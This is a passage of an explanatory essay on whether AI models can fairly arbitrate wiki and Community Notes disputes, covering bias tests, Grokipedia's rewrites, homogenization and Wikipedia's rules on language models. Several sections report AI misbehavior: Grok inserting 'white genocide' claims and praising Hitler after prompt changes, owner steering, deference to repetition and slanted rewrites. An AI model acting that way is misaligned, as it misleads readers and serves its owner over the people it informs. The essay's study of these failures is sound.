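Republicans make more of the requests to Grok, and Democrats more of those to Perplexity. People may just prefer the bot they already use, but this also lets each side of an argument choose its own arbiter. In a survey experiment, Renault and colleagues found that when people knew which bot had written a fact-check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

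The losing side may therefore reject even an accurate verdict because of who gave it, leaving the dispute unsettled. Community Notes displays a note only after contributors who usually disagree have approved it, while Grok's replies appear without anyone's approval. X could measure how much approval the replies would get by having Community Notes contributors rate a random sample of them, with Grok's name removed from half.

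## Political slant and the influence of the model's owner

People who reject a verdict because of which model gave it may just be loyal to their party, but they could also be right that the model is unfair. A model can be unfair to one side of a dispute in at least four ways. It can lean steadily in one political direction, give inconsistent verdicts, or defer to whoever argues longest or most confidently. Its owner can also steer it on purpose. A model that passes a test for one of these faults may still have the others.

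### Four faults and how to test for them

Suppose a model has to choose between Ana's sentence and Ben's. If it is biased towards congestion charges, it will tend to choose Ben's, and to favour people like him on every other article about road pricing. A tester can't detect this bias from a single verdict, because Ben may simply have the better evidence. The tester can instead write a reversed version of the dispute, in which the council opposes the charge and counted 6% more cars at twelve junctions. The model is biased if it accepts the 6% fall for the whole city but points out that the 6% rise covers only twelve junctions.

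An inconsistent model might side with whichever argument comes first. Its verdicts may favour neither side over a thousand disputes and still be arbitrary. Researchers can test for this by presenting each dispute in both orders and with several wordings of the instructions, then counting how often the verdict changes.

A model would be showing deference if Ana posted twelve comments repeating her point with growing certainty, Ben posted two, and the model switched to Ana's side. On a wiki, this would favor the editors with the most spare time. A tester can add comments that contain no new evidence and see whether the verdict changes. The test also needs a version that adds a good independent traffic study, since a model that never changed its verdict would otherwise pass.

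Steering by the model's owner is the hardest kind of slant to detect. From outside it can look like ordinary political bias, but the owner can change it overnight and may apply it to only a few subjects. A test covering a hundred common political topics could miss it. Testers would have to compare disputes that touch the owner's interests with similar disputes that don't, and repeat the comparison after every update.

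### What the laboratories measure

The large AI companies mostly test how their models answer one person at a time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, worded from liberal to conservative. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, a version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). The scoring covered five faults, such as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, or covering one side better than the other.

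GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). The model was nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than conservative ones, though The Decoder reports that this gap seemed smaller than in earlier models.

The result for charged prompts suggests that heated wording can make a model less even-handed, so a model acting as arbiter might defer to the angrier editor. But the test doesn't show whether this would happen in a dispute, because each prompt came from one user rather than two opposing editors.

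Anthropic tests its Claude models with pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. A pair might ask for one essay arguing that the congestion charge worked and another arguing that it failed, and a fair model would put equal effort into both. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* reports that on 1,350 paired prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

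Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition, but users would probably say it does if they got a polite evasion while the other side got an essay.

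These results are encouraging for chatbots, but they are weak evidence about arbiters. A model could write equally good essays for Ana and Ben and still pick Ben's sentence whenever it had to choose. OpenAI also left web search out of its test (*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*), although an arbiter would need to find and select sources.

### Questionnaires, votes and other languages

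Researchers outside the companies have often given models political questionnaires. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shows how much the results depend on how the questions are asked. The team gave the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format, order of options and other details, and ran the test in 14 languages.

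Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position. A wiki that measured a model's lean in English therefore couldn't assume the same lean in Polish or Korean. OpenAI, which started with American English, says early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions. Both findings could be true if the kinds of bias stay the same while the amounts differ.

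Votes are closer to decisions than questionnaire answers are. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) compares the votes that models predict with those that real parties cast in several countries. Comparing models with parties directly makes a model's political lean easier to interpret. However, a policy preference does not necessarily affect how a model reads evidence. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the effect of giving models political personas varied with the task and the dataset and did not simply follow from the persona's place on the political compass, so how a model judges has to be tested on judging tasks.

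### When models judge

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges of answers that were either clearly left-leaning, clearly right-leaning or balanced. The researchers chose these three to cover the political range they had found among models. The judges told the answers apart well, but they did not place the balanced one exactly at the centre, and they strongly penalized the right-leaning one. They agreed closely with each other (0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

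Agreement among models from different companies is therefore poor evidence of fairness. If Ana appealed one model's decision to a panel of three, the panel might have the same political slant she was complaining about.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It uses a Claude model to judge pairs of answers about international conflicts. The judge names the country that any inconsistency favours and quotes both answers in support. When the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, the scores changed only slightly. Names might matter more in a real dispute, where the judge has to decide who is right, not just whether two answers treat the countries alike.

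In the largest of these tests, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), each of four models rated both the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,394 members of governments around the world. The scale ran from "strongly biased against" the subject to "strongly biased in favor", and the instructions defined neutrality based on Wikipedia's NPOV policy.

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
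|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.2% |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. But the verdict depended far more on the judge than on the encyclopedia. Under the same written policy, Claude would send about 75 of every 100 articles back for correction, and DeepSeek about 13. Older models also erred in opposite directions when checking single sentences for slanted wording.

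Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human ratings, so it is hard to say which judge was right. When they removed the definition of neutrality for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings did not change. The definition therefore probably didn't tilt the result towards Wikipedia. It also seems to have had little effect on the judgements, which is worrying for a wiki that hopes to control a model by giving it the rules.

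### What Grokipedia copied and what it rewrote

When Grokipedia launched, 56% of its articles carried a notice that the text came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly the whole site and found that these articles stayed very close to the originals. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, only 7% carried the notice. Grok had therefore mostly kept Wikipedia's text on uncontested subjects and written its own on contested ones.

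Some rewrites changed an article's whole approach. Wikipedia's article on masculism cited many scholars who consider the movement anti-feminist or misogynist, while Grokipedia's said the movement's main claims rest on "verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone". Triedman and Mantzarlis picked out only a handful of such cases and say the sample is far too small to support a general conclusion.

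Hadad and colleagues found less change in the articles' narratives. They mapped who did what to whom in 395 widely read pages on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and whether the text presented each interaction as support or conflict. Both sites portrayed more than three quarters of the people and organizations in almost the same way. The introductions differed more. Grokipedia's were more flattering about several Republicans, including Donald Trump and Marco Rubio, and put less emphasis on the controversies around them. A language model labelled the introductions, so some individual labels may be wrong.

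The sources differ too. Among the Grokipedia articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia never adopted that blacklist. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used outside ratings, and sites with very low scores made up three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's.

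Grokipedia also cited about a thousand of Grok's own conversations with users. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from Grok's answer then appeared near the start of his Grokipedia article. Grokipedia thus deferred indirectly to one user, whose hostile question helped shape what every reader of the article saw.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) classified almost 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles from September 2026. The share of citations to academic work was 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. The share to user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia. In articles on history and society, academic work averaged 36% of citations on Wikipedia and 14% on Grokipedia.

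Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's most-cited sources. The later study is probably the better guide here because it classified each work, not just the website, so it counted scholarly books that Wikipedia cites without a link or through Google Books. Neither count shows whether the sources support the text.

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) scored the political leaning of the news outlets cited in 17,790 pairs of articles. The scores differed little where Grokipedia had stayed close to Wikipedia. When the texts diverged, Grokipedia's sources tended to be further right than Wikipedia's, especially in articles on religion and history, but they still leaned left overall. The outlet ratings are American, so they may be a poor fit for articles about other countries.

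### Which way the biographies moved

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) measured the direction of the changes in biographies of American politicians. They used a classifier that estimates, for each sentence, how likely it is that the author supports conservatives or liberals. Their measure of lean is the average probability of conservative support minus the average probability of liberal support.

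For example, Wikipedia reports only that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia begins its sentence about the signing with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 for Wikipedia's version to almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democratic biographies barely differed on average (0.001). The pattern was nearly identical in November, after the apparent mass rewrite in March.

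The average for Democrats combines shifts in both directions. Koch and Posztos compared the biographies with politicians' congressional voting scores, which run from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). On average, the shift between the two encyclopedias varied linearly with the voting score.

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The line crosses zero at a score of about −0.3, so Democrats more liberal than that moved left and more moderate ones moved right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia spreads politicians further apart on the political spectrum and does not favour a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician as a supporter would.

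This is a good explanation of most of the pattern, but the stretching isn't symmetrical. By their formula, a Republican with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, while a Democrat with a score of −0.5 moves left by less than 0.05. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions at greater length. Grokipedia's articles are generally longer, although the result held among the pairs closest in length.

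Vlahos and colleagues found something similar outside the United States. Grokipedia portrayed politicians from economically right-wing parties more favourably, and those from parties that support LGBT equality less favourably. The politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and only 6% in Wikipedia's.

### How much of this is Musk?

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and promised something better, so one would expect a rightward shift if he had steered Grok. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect that Grokipedia's creators chose the shift deliberately, because it is strongest in contested articles. But xAI has not published the instructions Grok used to write the articles. The same shift could come from the choice of sources, or from telling a model to find whatever Wikipedia had left out.

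Koch and Posztos tested directly for one form of steering, a bonus for candidates Musk backed. The 27 Republicans in recent election races where Musk's political group, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the group's money. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the result rules out a large bonus. The test wouldn't detect an instruction that helped all Republicans equally, or one that concerned only Musk and his companies.

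When a researcher asked, Grok rated its own encyclopedia articles as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia's. Something in the way xAI had Grok write them may have pushed it away from its usual judgement. But the small gap could also reflect the greater length of Grok's articles, which gives any judge more to object to.

xAI's changes to the Grok chatbot on X are better documented. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. That July, the instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and xAI removed the line after Grok had posted praise of Adolf Hitler. A few words in a prompt can therefore change how a model treats every user on the same day. Someone who wanted to do the same to Wikipedia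 would have to win over thousands of volunteers.

### Human editors lean too

The volunteers have political views of their own. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that found bias in many of Wikipedia's articles on American politics, with its strength and direction changing over time. They also cite a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to associate right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. Negative wording isn't always unfair, since even a neutral account of a scandal contains some. But the four judges also rated Wikipedia as more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration.

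Part of the reason may be who edits Wikipedia. According to the same review, its editors are predominantly Western, young, white and male. Ana could reasonably object that a panel of such people is no more neutral than a model.

Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, complains that Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work. An omission like this can remain for years if nobody who cares about it edits the page. Adair thinks AI could add balance to articles that need it.

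The best defence of human editors is that their biases can partly cancel out, whereas a single model has no counterpart with opposing biases to offset its own. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research showing that Wikipedia articles with more revisions are less biased, which fits the idea that people correct each other. This only works if both sides take part. Community Notes goes further by treating raters as partisan and requiring support from people who usually disagree.

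### Who sets the standard?

A defender of AI arbiters can reply that a model's lean is at least measurable. Researchers can easily have a model judge the same dispute a thousand times with the names changed, which they can't do with a Wikipedia editor. Developers can then retrain the model to reduce the lean, and OpenAI's 30% reduction suggests that this helps.

This reply is strongest for inconsistency and deference. Ana and Ben can disagree about congestion charges and still agree that the order of their arguments shouldn't matter, and that repeating a claim twelve times doesn't make it truer. A wiki could reasonably refuse any model whose rulings changed with order or repetition.

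Correcting a political lean requires someone to decide where the centre is. Koch and Posztos measure Grokipedia against Wikipedia, so their results can't show which of the two is closer to neutral. A reader who thinks Wikipedia leans left could see Grokipedia's rightward shift as a partial correction. Even the mirrored dispute about the council requires someone to decide that the two versions are equivalent.

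Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". AI companies also choose their definitions under political pressure. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". A July 2025 executive order aimed to keep such systems out of government, although it was unclear how companies could comply. Retraining a model to remove a political lean is technically much the same as adding one, so outsiders need to know what target the company trained it towards.

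The companies' targets may also be wrong for an encyclopedia. Suppose nine good studies find that a congestion charge reduced traffic and one finds that it didn't. A model that treats both sides with equal depth would do well on Anthropic's test, but an article that gave them equal space would break Wikipedia's NPOV policy, which requires proportionate coverage.

Human arbiters can't avoid choosing a standard either. Wikipedia's editors chose theirs, and they argue about it on public pages where anyone can propose a change. They could choose a model's standard the same way, with editors from opposing camps writing the mirrored disputes and agreeing on what equal treatment would mean before seeing any results. They would also need the owner to tell them whenever the model or its instructions changed, because a test of last month's model is weak evidence about a version retrained since then.

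## The risk of making contested accounts uniform

Even a model with no political lean would have the same tendencies on every page it ruled on. Suppose Wikipedia has articles on congestion charges in forty cities, each with its own group of editors. Some begin with traffic counts, others with air quality or the cost to people who drive to work at night. If one model settled the disputes on all forty, the articles could come to share wording, sources, viewpoints, or mistakes.

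Similar wording is tolerable in an encyclopedia, but a narrower range of sources and viewpoints would leave readers with less information. Shared mistakes would be the hardest problem to notice, because a tool like CLAIRE, which looks for contradictions between articles, can't detect an error that every article repeats.

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that models favour common phrasings and opinions over rare ones because they learn to predict likely text. They also cite evidence that later training on human feedback reduces variety further. Compromise texts can leave out positions that few people hold, and a model used on many pages repeats the omission on all of them. People may also stop contributing sources and objections once a model has answered.

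### Similar wording

The evidence that language models make writing more uniform is strongest for wording. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers. The meaning stayed nearly the same, but the variance in writing complexity, a measure of how much the texts differed in style, fell by 21% to 50% depending on the model and the type of text.

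The team also tracked about 780,000 stories, abstracts and local news articles published since 2018. Variance declined in all three groups after ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. A rise in AI-written text predicted a later fall in variance for stories and abstracts, but not for news. The team suggest that newsroom editing may have weakened the effect. This is plausible, but the news data covered only 71 months, so the test could easily have missed a link.

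Little of this is a loss for encyclopedia articles, where editors often want a uniform style. A reader who goes from the article on London's congestion charge to the one on Stockholm's gains nothing from a change in style.

Talk pages are different because editors there learn from how people write. If twenty comments have passed through the same model, a closer will find it harder to tell whether they came from twenty people or from one person with twenty accounts.

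### A narrower range of claims

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on whether different models produce similar ideas. The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

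Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the raw scores suggest.

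Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, who might well make the same comparison quite often.

A result about metaphors and mottos is a poor guide to factual text. Nothing is lost if 25 models agree on the year a charge began. The result is more relevant to choices with several reasonable answers, such as which effects of the charge to mention first.

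Jiang and colleagues also found that models' ratings matched human ratings less well when the 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers disagreed among themselves. This finding applies more directly to an arbiter, because wiki disputes often involve such disagreement.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded English prompts on each of 155 topics. They split the answers into 70 million factual claims, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the diversity of the claims using a measure that ecologists apply to species.

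diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Ten equally common groups score 10. If one group makes up 91% of a model's claims and the other nine make up 1% each, the score is only about 1.6.

The best model, GPT-5, had an average diversity score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, about 19% more, and the method probably understates the gap. But diversity had risen over three years in most model families, and giving models web pages raised it by about 70% on average compared with relying on training alone.

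The measure has a weakness for this purpose because a false claim adds as much diversity as a neglected true one. Small models scored higher than large ones, and mistakes may explain some of that lead. Still, the result is a good reason for a wiki to require a model to search before it advises on what an article should cover.

### Five editors or one model

Suppose five editors vote on whether a source supports a sentence, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five are right in 16.8% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and exactly three in 30.9%. The majority is therefore correct in about 84% of cases, compared with 70% for each editor alone.

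If all five instead ask the same model and follow its answer, they effectively have one vote between them. The majority is then right as often as the model is, whether that is 70% or 90% of the time. At 90%, the editors would have done better to follow the model.

| Who decides | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Five editors following a model that is right 70% of the time | 700 |
| Five independent editors, each right 70% of the time | 837 |
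| Four such editors and a model that is right 90% of the time, with one vote each | 890 |
| Five editors following a model that is right 90% of the time | 900 |
| Nine independent editors, each right 70% of the time | 901 |

A good enough model can therefore be more accurate than a small group, and few disputes attract nine careful editors. Real editors also aren't fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and early votes influence later ones. If the five editors followed the first speaker in half of their disputes, their accuracy would fall from 84% to about 77%.

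The table doesn't show what happens after a mistake. The five independent editors make 163 wrong decisions per 1,000, but all five are wrong in only about two of those. In the rest, at least one editor voted for the right answer and has a reason to reopen the question. The five editors who follow the better model make only 100 wrong decisions per 1,000, but none of them objects to any of those decisions.

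Giving the model one vote among five preserves these objections and lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. This works only if the editors decide before they see the model's answer.

### Models share mistakes

A wiki could try to restore independence by asking several models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even after the team accounted for shared developers.

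Some of this overlap is unavoidable because one wrong answer is usually more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. But it limits how much voting helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

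In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models share specific misconceptions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

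Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus users had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT's release, and found none. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The users are skilled forecasters who beat all three models, and newcomers to a wiki may be more willing to defer to a model than they are.

Models do differ on less clear-cut material. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the X posts they both checked, and opposite ratings to 13.6%. A wiki could use such disagreements to decide which cases people should review first. People should still check a sample of the cases where the models agree.

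### Do AI notes replace human ones?

Independent judgement also depends on people continuing to contribute. In November 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that an AI writer had published 1,143 notes since September, more than twice as many as the next contributor. Its subtitle said AI writers weren't replacing humans "yet". By May 2026, when eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, Indicator argued that AI writers were now replacing humans. The online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* shows the AI share, which includes collaborative notes, peaking at 58.8% on May 5.

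AI writers' share of notes can grow without displacing human writers. If people write 100 notes and AI writers add another 100, the human share falls by half. Purnell found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline, while AI writers went from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. This is good evidence that AI notes at first added to human notes rather than replacing them, but the data end before AI writers reached half of visible notes.

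With the 86% rise that Miller and colleagues reported, for every 100 Helpful notes before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If the AI share was still 53.6%, as the tracker showed in mid-May, people wrote about 86 of those. AI writers would then have added about 100 Helpful notes while human ones fell by about 14. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months, and the true fall could be somewhat larger or smaller.

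AI writers may not have caused that fall. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), a study since extended to June 2026, found that people were already leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports that the number of monthly note writers fell by 8.4% in 2025, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%.

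The Grok chatbot may have drawn some people away from Community Notes before AI writers joined. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that people use chatbots instead, but they have no evidence of cause. Another change that spring could have produced the same pattern.

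Grok mostly answers where there is no note to replace, since 84.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had no note of any kind. But the data can't show how many people would have written a note if Grok had not already answered.

It is also unclear whether people would stop writing because AI notes get published instead of theirs. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note had just passed the publication threshold with those whose first note had just missed it. Publication had no clear effect on whether they wrote again. Losing even a few regulars could do more damage, since the top 1% of authors have written 36% of Helpful notes since 2024. X could test whether AI notes discourage human writers by keeping AI notes off a random tenth of posts and counting how many notes people write there.

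On Wikipedia, fewer newcomers may become skilled editors if language models take over small edits. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models. Experienced editors used them to take on a wider range of work and knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's rules. Newcomers could produce text more easily, but they had to judge it before they had learned how, and other editors often rejected the result. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. But people have traditionally learned the rules by making small edits, so a wiki that hands all of those edits to a model may later have few people able to check the model's decisions.

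### Differences between language editions

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, whose editors make many decisions separately. The Swedish article on Stockholm's congestion charge can rely on Swedish reports that editors of the English article have never read. A single arbiter for both might treat the English account as the standard and the Swedish one as a deviation.

Wright and colleagues found some support for this worry. They compared models' claims about eight countries with the English Wikipedia and with a local-language edition. The claims reflected the English edition significantly more for five countries and the local edition significantly more for none. All the prompts were in English, so asking in the local language might narrow the gap.

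Web search helped some countries more than others. It added more variety on topics where the search results were more varied, and the team searched from the United States. An arbiter for the Swedish Wikipedia would therefore need Swedish sources as well as a model that writes good Swedish.

The effect could also build up over time. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that models underuse rarer words and forms, and that later models trained on their output will use them even less. The argument is about language, but something similar could happen to facts if an arbiter brought the Swedish article into line with the English one and later models learned from both.

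Many differences between editions aren't worth keeping. If two editions give different years for the same event, at least one probably needs correcting. A small edition can also keep a one-sided article for years because only a few like-minded people edit it. A model that compared editions and listed the differences would be very useful in both cases. If it also chose which version to keep, editors would lose an independent account to check its choice against.

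### Finding neglected views

Language models can also add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse, and Wright and colleagues found that access to web pages did too, by their measure. A model can search in many languages and read far more than Ana or Ben would, so it may well find a good study they both missed.

Asking a model to imagine what a neglected group thinks is less reliable. The review by Sourati and colleagues cites studies in which models could voice different perspectives on request, but often gave only a group's average view or a stereotype. Wikipedia also needs published sources, so it would be better to ask the model to find what members of the group have written.

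Purnell found that AI-written Community Notes had an average of 2.2 links, compared with 1.4 for human notes. AI writers mostly cited large news organizations and fact-checkers such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes, but they also cited Al Jazeera about 1,000 times and the *Hindustan Times* about 450 times. Human notes relied heavily on X's own pages and a service that detects cryptocurrency scams, partly because people write many notes about scams. AI notes therefore brought in more journalism, though from well-known outlets.

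A more direct test would use articles that specialists had found to be missing a view with good support in published sources. Researchers could count how many of these views a model found and how many fringe claims it suggested along with them. Counting the fringe claims matters because prompting a model for variety will also turn up weak material, and NPOV doesn't require an article to include every view. If the model found a study of night-shift cleaners who pay the congestion charge, Ana and Ben would still have to decide whether it deserved a sentence.

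## What a good AI mediator would do

A model that mediated between Ana and Ben on Wikipedia would have to follow rules that editors wrote mainly to keep out machine-written text. These rules restrict writing by a model more than they restrict advice from one.

### What Wikipedia's rules allow

On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. The previous guideline covered only writing new articles from scratch.

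Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allows two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition, but Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires someone skilled in both languages to review the translation.

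Editors narrowed the first exception within a week. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a version with "basic copyedits" instead of "refinements". Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but is not itself a rule, limits basic copyedits to small fixes such as correcting punctuation or splitting a long sentence.

This rules out much of what the Habermas Machine does well. If a model wrote a compromise sentence for the article, the sentence would probably count as generated text, even if Ana and Ben liked it. But according to the information page, editors may still ask a model to criticize a passage or find places where an article contradicts itself, as long as they judge the suggestions themselves. Ana and Ben could therefore learn from a model that the council's report covers only twelve junctions, then write the sentence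 themselves.

Talk pages have a separate rule. *Latest news from Centralized discussions* (Bri, Smallbones and Soni, 2025) reports that a request for comment closed in January 2025 with a consensus to discount "obvious use of generative LLMs" in discussions. Editors may strike out or collapse comments that a model obviously wrote, and people who keep posting them risk a block. According to the information page, this is because a comment is useful in a discussion only if it represents an actual person's thoughts.

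That is a good reason to ignore someone who has a chatbot argue for them. It is a weaker reason to ignore a mediator, who isn't supposed to have a side. Still, the page makes no exception for mediators, so a model would need the community's permission to post advice. Otherwise a human volunteer would have to read the advice and make the points in their own words.

The German Wikipedia is stricter. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that a ban covering articles and discussion pages passed by 208 votes to 108 in February 2026. Editors may still use AI for translation, spelling and grammar, and for research if they evaluate the results themselves. Even some supporters thought including discussion pages was excessive. Several opponents argued that such a big decision should need a two-thirds majority, and the 65.8% in favour fell just short of that. An AI mediator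 that posted its own comments on discussion pages would almost certainly break the rule, but a volunteer could use a model to look for sources.

### Why editors and fact-checkers want people to decide

One reason for the English guideline was the amount of text that models can produce. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, as saying that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. A mediator that two editors had invited would add very little text by comparison.

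Another editor, Barkeep49, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians that humans write their content, a reason that would apply even to a perfect model. Zhou and colleagues found signs of the same attitude in their interviews with editors. One experienced editor received high praise for copyediting a section, although ChatGPT had done the work. Another had seen people severely criticize an article for being AI-generated. The two stories concern different texts, but they suggest that some editors care where a text came from as well as how good it is.

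There is a reason for this beyond prejudice. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, a longtime editor who works for the organization, explains that editors used to judge how far to trust a stranger partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject. A model can now give anyone's writing those qualities.

Jimmy Wales told Thoma (2026), in *Jimmy Wales*, that he expects AI to support editors more and more but not to replace their judgement. He thinks models still make too many errors to be the final author of an article. He also objects that nobody outside xAI knows what data and instructions lie behind Grokipedia. Better models will weaken his objection about errors, but only xAI can disclose the data and instructions.

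Professional fact-checkers have similar views about notes on social media. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports what 29 of them said about Community Notes and AI note writers. They thought AI could help draft notes, find earlier fact-checks and combine different contributions into a balanced overview, but many said it should not publish notes without human oversight. One worried that a model built in one part of the world would misread questions from another.

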